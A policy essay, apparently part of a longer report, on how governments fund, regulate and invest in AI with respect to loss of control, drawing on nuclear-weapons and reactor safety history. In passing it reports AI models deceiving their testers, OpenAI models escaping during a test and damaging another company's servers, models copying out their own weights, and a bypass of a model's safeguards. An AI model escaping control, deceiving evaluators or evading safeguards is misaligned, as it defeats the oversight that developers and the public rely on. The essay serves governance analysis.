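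Another study suggests that the profit motive can improve safety. Starting in 1999, American utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 nuclear reactors to companies that sell electricity at market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in safety at those reactors with changes at the others over the same period. This difference-in-differences method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the sales. Fires, serious enforcement actions, workers' radiation exposure and malfunctions that caused unplanned power changes all fell after the sales, relative to the other reactors, though the estimates were noisy.

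Hausman thinks the new owners took better care of their reactors because shutdowns were expensive. A 2,000-megawatt plant that sells electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour loses $120,000 in revenue every hour it is closed. The old utilities had less to lose, because regulators set their prices to cover their costs. Davis and Wolfram's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* found that the change made reactors about 10% more efficient, mainly through fewer and shorter outages.

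However, this is weak evidence about state ownership, because the sellers were mostly private companies. The safety improvement is also disputed. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply.

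Hausman also warns that none of these measures captures the risk of a catastrophe, and that limited liability gives owners too little reason to prevent one. Her explanation depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant. AI companies also lose revenue when they withdraw a faulty model, but the United States has no AI regulator with similar powers. Without one, a company has more reason to fix faults that annoy customers than to look for faults that might cause a catastrophe.

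### Why nuclear weapons got locks

States have also kept some very dangerous technologies under control while competing fiercely. They had about 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak in the 1980s, and no accident has set off a nuclear explosion.

Avoiding an accidental nuclear explosion took luck as well as care. In January 1961, an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of its hydrogen bombs went through most of the steps needed to explode. A single low-voltage switch stopped it. In 1968, the United States required that each new weapon have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of accidental nuclear explosion over its lifetime in normal conditions, and less than a one-in-a-million chance in an accident such as a fire or crash. But the military was slow to replace its older weapons. Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013) describes how the engineer Bob Peurifoy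 spent years trying to persuade it to do so. No government has set a comparable numerical safety standard for AI escaping control.

Governments also worried that someone would use a weapon without permission. In 1960, members of Congress visited NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, with little more than a lone American sentry to prevent an unauthorised take-off. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe. The locks, called permissive action links, stop a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Commanders objected that the locks might fail or the codes might arrive too late, and America's long-range missiles did not get similar locks until later. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said the launch code for those missiles was eight zeros for years so that entering it wouldn't delay a launch, but the Air Force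 denies this.

Soviet leaders had the same fear and trusted their officers less. In the early years, they reportedly kept warheads in KGB custody, apart from missiles and aircraft. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) reports that Soviet planners later considered a fully automatic system to retaliate if a nuclear attack killed the leadership, but decided to keep human officers in it. These precautions are some of the best historical support for Max Tegmark's view that authoritarian rulers will restrain a technology to protect their own power.

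Leaders accepted precautions partly because they had seen what a nuclear weapon does to a city, and because a stolen bomb, or one used without authorisation, threatened their own authority. The precautions also barely hindered the weapon's use, since a bomb with a lock is just as destructive as one without, and entering the code takes little time. Even the state with the bitter rival in the worked example would accept precautions that hindered it so little. If they cut its chance of losing control from 7% to 3%, they would be worth having unless they reduced its chance of winning by more than about 10 percentage points.

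Similar locks for AI would probably be more burdensome and less effective. A bomb is useful as a deterrent even though it is almost always switched off, while an AI agent is useful only when it is running and has access to other systems. An AI agent might also try to get around its locks, which a bomb can't do. So the history of nuclear locks is a good reason to expect states to adopt precautions against AI escaping control that require little sacrifice, but not to expect them to give up speed.

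The US and the Soviet Union both built nuclear submarines in secret during an arms race, but they treated reactor safety very differently. The US Navy has run its reactors for more than 7,000 reactor-years without an accident. The Soviet Union rushed its first nuclear missile submarine, K-19, into service without a backup cooling system, and in 1961 a reactor leak killed eight of the crew within weeks. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the American programme for three decades, answered to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission as well as the Navy, so commanders could not easily overrule him on safety.

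Civilian reactors also seem to benefit from independent checks. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it in the 1970s and created a separate safety regulator. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that a 10% longer operating-licence review is associated with about 4% fewer reportable safety events each month. Regulators presumably spent longer on the designs they doubted, so the reviews may have helped more than this suggests. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board similarly puts promotion and safety under one official.

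### What secrecy hides and what it protects

Secrecy can stop people from learning from each other's accidents. The operators at Chernobyl might have acted differently if they had known about the accident at Leningrad. AI laboratories use similar methods, so if a model deceives its testers in one laboratory, models in the others may do the same. OpenAI told the public about its models' breakout in July 2026, but a classified programme probably couldn't have done so. Even civilian regulators can be secretive. *The NRC and Nuclear Power Safety in 2014* (2015), by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, accused the American nuclear regulator of improperly hiding information from the public.

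There are good reasons to keep some things secret, however. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) notes that physicists, not generals, began keeping nuclear research secret, and suggests that the law they helped inspire could be a precedent for classifying dangerous AI research. Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts consider the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, a strategic risk because thieves could turn the model into a weapon. Drexel and Kelley point out that thieves could also remove its safety features. The developer would then have little say over what happened to the model, even if it had spent months making it controllable.

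Secrecy might also make a race less intense. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams cut fewer corners when they don't know how close their rivals are. But secrecy made neither side more careful in the missile race of the late 1950s. It let many Americans believe that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States ordered hundreds of its own. By 1961, satellite photographs showed that the Soviets had only a handful.

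Governments can keep a weapon secret and still be open about its safety. In December 1962, a senior Pentagon official publicly described America's new nuclear locks, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to install its own. A government could likewise protect a model's weights while telling other developers how the model escaped and was caught. Such reports might reveal some of what the model can do, so a government in a close race would be reluctant to share them. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) accepts that a single government project could improve security but warns that a careless one might do more damage than leaving development to companies. Rickover's reactors suggest that a secret project can be careful if its inspectors have enough power and don't depend on the people who want results.

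## What do governments demand about control when they pay for or regulate AI?

Governments make few public demands about loss of control when they invest in AI companies. They ask for more when they fund research on the problem or regulate the companies that might cause it. But the research grants are small, and Congress hasn't passed the toughest rules its members have proposed.

### Research on keeping AI under control

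Britain has the best-documented public fund for alignment research. Its AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, a week after the White House called for similar funding, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million. More than 800 applicants sought funding, and 60 projects received an average of about £450,000 each.

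The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three of the projects. LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building an AI in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. It trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of hidden agendas. Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are working on rules and incentives for AI systems, including what a system should remember and forget. A Stanford group is testing a training method that follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model the training will produce. None of this work can restrain a frontier model yet, but all of it concerns human control over AI, not censorship or hacking.

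The £27 million is a mix of public and private money. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and the other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and several charities. In February the institute promised that applications for a second round would open in the summer. According to the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, a similar programme is now unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. The first round had 13 applicants for every grant, so a shortage of proposals probably doesn't explain the change.

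The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund ambitious research, began with a more radical plan. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aimed to give AI systems "quantitative safety guarantees", with nine teams working on one strand, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). In the original design, engineers would first write a mathematical model of whatever the AI would act on, such as a power grid, and specify the harm to avoid. The AI would then have to prove that, according to the model, the chance of that harm stayed below an agreed limit. A separate program would check the proof before the AI could act.

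Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. But the guarantee is only as good as the model and the specification. A proof that an AI won't black out the grid doesn't rule out that it will copy itself to another server, unless the specification also covers that.

In late 2025, ARIA turned away from the machine-learning strand of the programme and put more effort into its mathematical tools. It later shifted towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. One reason ARIA (2025) gave was that AI might change society sooner than expected, so the programme needed to have an effect sooner. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes eight new projects, with £22 million in funding, that will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware is secure. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting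 code on Android devices. This is narrower than the original plan but still useful, because removing software flaws stops a model from using them to break out of a test. The model might still steal a password or persuade someone to help it.

The US National Science Foundation started a comparable $20 million programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, in 2023, funded partly by the charity Open Philanthropy. The White House's AI Action Plan recommended control research but gave no budget for it. China's main natural science foundation has included alignment among the generative AI topics it funds. Neither government publishes its total spending on loss-of-control research, so any ranking of their spending would be a guess.

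### How the sums compare

The British figures are detailed enough to set safety beside capability.

| British public funding | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £240 million | Testing and research on misuse, loss of control and other risks |
| Addition for the institute, October 2026 | £120 million | The same |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Mathematical guarantees, now mainly for secure software and hardware |
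| Alignment Project, first round | £27 million, partly private | Alignment research |
| UK Research and Innovation's AI funding, 2026 to 2030 | £1.6 billion | AI research and its use across the economy |
| Sovereign AI Unit | Up to £500 million, plus £60 million in October 2026 | British AI companies |

Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the institute's £240 million was part of £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. About 12% of the plan's money therefore went to an organisation whose job is to study risks. That is a respectable share, but Britain has no national champion building frontier AI, so it gives up less by being careful than the United States or China would.

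Britain also increased its planned funding after security incidents. DSIT (2025), the science and technology department, had planned to cut the institute's annual budget from £66 million to £60 million and hold it there until 2030, just enough to maintain its current work. A year later the government added £120 million, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had been involved in security incidents during tests, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the government spreads the addition over the same four years, the institute will have £90 million a year.

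This increase shows that the government is worried about AI, but not how worried it is about loss of control. Its statement was about cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats, and the same package gave £165 million to biosecurity, according to Ingham (2026), in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*. Such threats can arise without loss of control, for example when a terrorist uses AI to design a virus.

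All of these sums are tiny next to private spending on capability. Major American technology companies spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). That equals the Alignment Project's total funding every 45 minutes. Some of this gap is expected, because a data centre costs far more than a mathematician.

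Companies don't disclose enough to compare their spending on control with governments'. They publish test results, but generally not safety budgets. OpenAI came closest to disclosing one in July 2023, when it promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on controlling superintelligence. In 2024, after OpenAI had dissolved the team, Fortune reported that the team had never received that much.

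Even honest accounts would be hard to compare. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could count the cost as safety or as product development. Governments pay lower salaries and sometimes get free access to models. £5.6 million is a generous gift to academic researchers but less than a hundred-thousandth of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in March 2026. OpenAI presumably spends much more on its own safety staff, but it doesn't publish the figure.

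### Investors that ask for little

Sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings, own parts of several frontier AI companies. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and the Qatar Investment Authority has invested in xAI and Anthropic. Neither fund is publicly known to have made its investments conditional on alignment tests, a shutdown mechanism or slower development. The best-known security conditions in Gulf AI deals came from the US government, which wanted to keep China from getting American chips.

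The funds may have asked privately, or their stakes may be too small for them to insist. Companies don't necessarily want the funds to have more influence. In a memo to staff that WIRED published in July 2025, Dario Amodei explained why Anthropic would seek Gulf money despite his worries about enriching dictators. He wanted the investors to have a purely financial role, but admitted that the hope of future investment could give them some soft power. A fund with no say over safety can still affect it by helping a company train larger models.

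According to the Congressional Research Service, Chinese government investments in the country's AI firms often carry decision-making rights. It cites a study in which 71% of firms that had received both government and private venture capital got the government money first. The state is therefore often involved early enough to shape a company, when a demand for better control would be easiest to meet.

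The conditions Chinese funds are known for concern growth. Local governments have used investment funds to attract companies, often requiring fund managers to invest a multiple of the public money in the same city or province. In January 2025, the central government told them to stop creating funds for this purpose, relax the local investment requirements, and tolerate more losses on individual investments. Tolerating losses is sensible in venture capital, where most investments fail, but it also gives officials less reason to question reckless investments. China applies its rules on AI agents to developers through regulators, not through these funds.

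In the United States, the possible government stakes are much larger. According to a Financial Times report that Tom's Hardware summarised, Sam Altman proposed that every leading American AI developer put 5% of its equity into a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. OpenAI's 5% would be worth about $42.6 billion.

Established reports trace the 5% idea to OpenAI, though people sometimes attribute it to the Treasury. *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use any equity for Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. They had made no decision by mid-June, and the White House had published no details by July. The discussions reported so far were about sharing profits,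 with no mention of a safety condition. Trump hoped that if Americans benefited from AI, "they're gonna like it better", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026).

A stake like this could make the government less willing to stop a dangerous model. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) pointed out that the government would have a vested interest in decisions about limiting a release. If blocking a model cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the public's 5% stake would lose about $4 billion. The federal government could easily absorb that loss, but if the shares were in children's accounts, millions of parents would see the balance fall. That could make blocking a model politically difficult, just as Alaska's politicians have found it very hard to cut the dividend the state pays its residents.

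Altman's plan does have one advantage for safety. The fund would own shares in several competing AI companies, so it would have no financial reason to encourage a race between them, though it would still lose money if they all slowed down.

A Senate bill, S. 4825, goes much further. It would transfer a 50% stake in certain AI companies to a public fund, with voting rights and board seats. A commission could use those powers to demand better control, but it would be under pressure not to because it would also have to pay the public from the fund's growth. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, attacked Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for public stakes and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

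### What the European code requires

European regulators are unusually explicit about loss of control. The EU's AI Act puts binding duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ calculations. The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet those duties, but developers that don't sign it must still comply with the Act.

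The code names four risks that every signatory must assess. One is loss of control, which it defines as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The possible causes it lists include misalignment, deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed. For a model covered by the code, a company has to:

1. Work out how the model could cause a loss of control, and test for the relevant capabilities and propensities.
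2. Decide in advance what level of risk is unacceptable, and not go ahead if the model reaches it.
3. Add safeguards, including security against a model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company.
4. Give the EU's AI Office a report on the risks and safeguards, normally by the time the model goes on sale.
5. Report serious incidents, within five days if a model has copied itself out.

This is much closer to what safety researchers want than any known terms of state investments. The main weakness is that the company sets its own limits in the second step. A company that tolerates a lot of risk could follow the procedure and still release a model that others would consider dangerous. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models.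 A fine would at least give a company a reason to take the procedure seriously.

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. European governments have therefore accepted rules on loss of control for companies that they haven't accepted for their own armies. They have legal reasons for this, since national security is mainly each member state's responsibility, but the exemption doesn't reduce the risk of losing control of a military agent.

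National governments also resisted parts of the Act that threatened companies they wanted to support. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy pushed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on the most general models. France's public investment bank already owned shares in Mistral, the country's leading AI developer. The stake may not have caused France's position, since a government without shares might also want to protect a national champion. But the episode is the closest thing to a test of Axios's concern, and France argued for weaker rules while it held a stake.

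### Three proposals in Congress

Members of the US Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, has no binding federal safety standards.
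- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act would probably do the most about loss of control. Approval before release is a good way to keep a hacking tool from criminals, but a model can escape before anyone asks to release it, as OpenAI's models did during a test. An evaluator working inside the company would have a better chance of noticing the danger in time, and a limit on the growth of capabilities could stop the company from training the model at all. Under the liability rule, OpenAI would presumably have had to pay for damage to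 Hugging Face's servers. Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until the middle of 2028.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, already requires large developers to send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They must also report certain incidents, including when a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. None of the three federal proposals would override stronger state laws.

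The Trump administration has taken a different approach from these bills. An executive order in June lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, and rejects licensing, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. Yet the administration restricted Anthropic's models the same month, and Tom's Hardware reported that it had also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

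So both branches accept that the government may sometimes hold back a model. The administration prefers to decide case by case, while the bills would create a permanent regulator with a duty to check models. Case-by-case decisions are quicker, which could matter in an emergency. But they depend on whether the officials in charge believe the danger is real, and Trump dismissed the companies' warnings in September.

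### Does the funder know what it is paying for?

A government that demands a controllable model usually can't tell whether it has received one. The company trained the model, designed most of the tests and employs the people who understand the results. A model with hidden goals may also look exactly like one without them.

Independent tests matter because they can catch problems that a company's own tests miss. Suppose one model in five has a hidden tendency to deceive, and the company's tests catch half of these. About 11% of the models that pass will still have the problem. If the government runs a separate test that also catches half, and its misses are unrelated to the company's, the figure falls to about 6%. If the government only repeats the company's test and gets the same results, the figure stays at 11%.

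Britain has done the most to build this kind of independence. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing, and the ability to test leading models before release. But this early testing relies on close cooperation with the companies. If a company stopped cooperating, the institute could still test its public models, but would probably discover a problem only after release.

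American expertise has been less secure. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was already evaluating models when Trump signed the June order. Mueller reports that officials then told it to stop while they implemented the order, even though the order was supposed to give the government more access to models. Within weeks, the centre's director was meeting Anthropic about the restrictions on its models. The Cairo Review describes reports that Amazon's cloud business had alerted officials to the possible flaw that led to those restrictions, a way of bypassing the model's safeguards. If the reports are right, the government learned about the problem with Anthropic's model from another company.

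Dependence also lets each side assume that the other is handling the problem. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes policymakers in Washington who think the companies have AI under control, and people in the industry who expect regulation to fix the problem. The bills suggest that some members of Congress no longer trust the companies to have it under control. But a funder can easily make the same mistake by treating a safety clause in a contract as proof that somebody knows how to meet it.

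The Chinese government has more power over its companies, but it depends on their expertise too. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing can steer AI companies through registration, data rules and the allocation of computing power, so it has less need to take them over. A takeover could drive away the best researchers or leave them reporting to bureaucrats instead of experimenting.

### Should one government project build the most powerful AI?

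The most ambitious way for a state to get what it wants from AI companies would be to replace them with a single government project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who later founded an investment firm, made the best-known case for this in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the US government to be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, probably with the companies as contractors, much as aerospace firms build fighter jets for the government.

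Aschenbrenner's argument for safety depends on security. If China can steal an American model's weights, the United States has no lead and therefore no time to spare for alignment. He thought a startup couldn't defend itself against a determined intelligence service but that a government project might. If the project kept a lead of a year or two instead of a month or two, it could spend part of that time on making superintelligence safe. He also preferred a military chain of command, with its experience of nuclear weapons, to the judgment of a few chief executives.

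Herd (2025), in *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, adds that fewer projects mean fewer chances for a reckless one, and that governments are typically more patient than companies. Suppose five companies each have a 3% chance of losing control, and their failures are independent. The chance that at least one of them fails is

$$1-0.97^5 \approx 14\%$$

A single project would then be safer even if it were three or four times as dangerous as any one of the companies. But companies that use similar methods will probably fail in similar ways. If all five would succeed or fail together, the total risk is only 3%, and a single project would be safer only if it were less dangerous than each company. Merging American companies also wouldn't reduce the risk from a Chinese project, and might speed that project up.

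Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers three effects of centralisation. Competition between Western companies would end, but China might race harder in response, so the overall effect on racing is unclear. A single project could get more help with security, but would also attract more attention from spies. Power would also be more concentrated, because no rival company would have comparable AI to check whoever ran the project. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralisation would do more harm than good, mainly because of this concentration of power.

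Someone who cared only about AI escaping human control could accept Forethought's worry about power and still favour a single project. But *The Manhattan Trap* argues that such a project would provoke a race, leaving its builders less time to develop methods of control.

The weakest part of Aschenbrenner's case is probably the assumption that leaders would spend their lead on safety. A long lead would let them do this, but they might use it to get further ahead. A president who thought the danger was imaginary would have no reason to pause, and nobody at another American company could warn the public by describing what that company's models had done. Herd is more sympathetic to government control, but also thinks it could worsen the race and is unsure whether it would help overall.

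Alex Karp, the head of the defence software company Palantir, thinks AI companies underestimate the chance of nationalisation. Fortune (2026) reported him saying in June 2026 that he had been warning other technology leaders about it for six months. The Cairo Review considers a formal takeover unlikely without a crisis, but expects the American government to gain control in stages. Officials would first get more information about models, then a say over their release, and then priority access for the military and intelligence agencies. The companies would remain private, and the government could gain most of an owner's powers without ever deciding who was responsible for keeping the AI under control.
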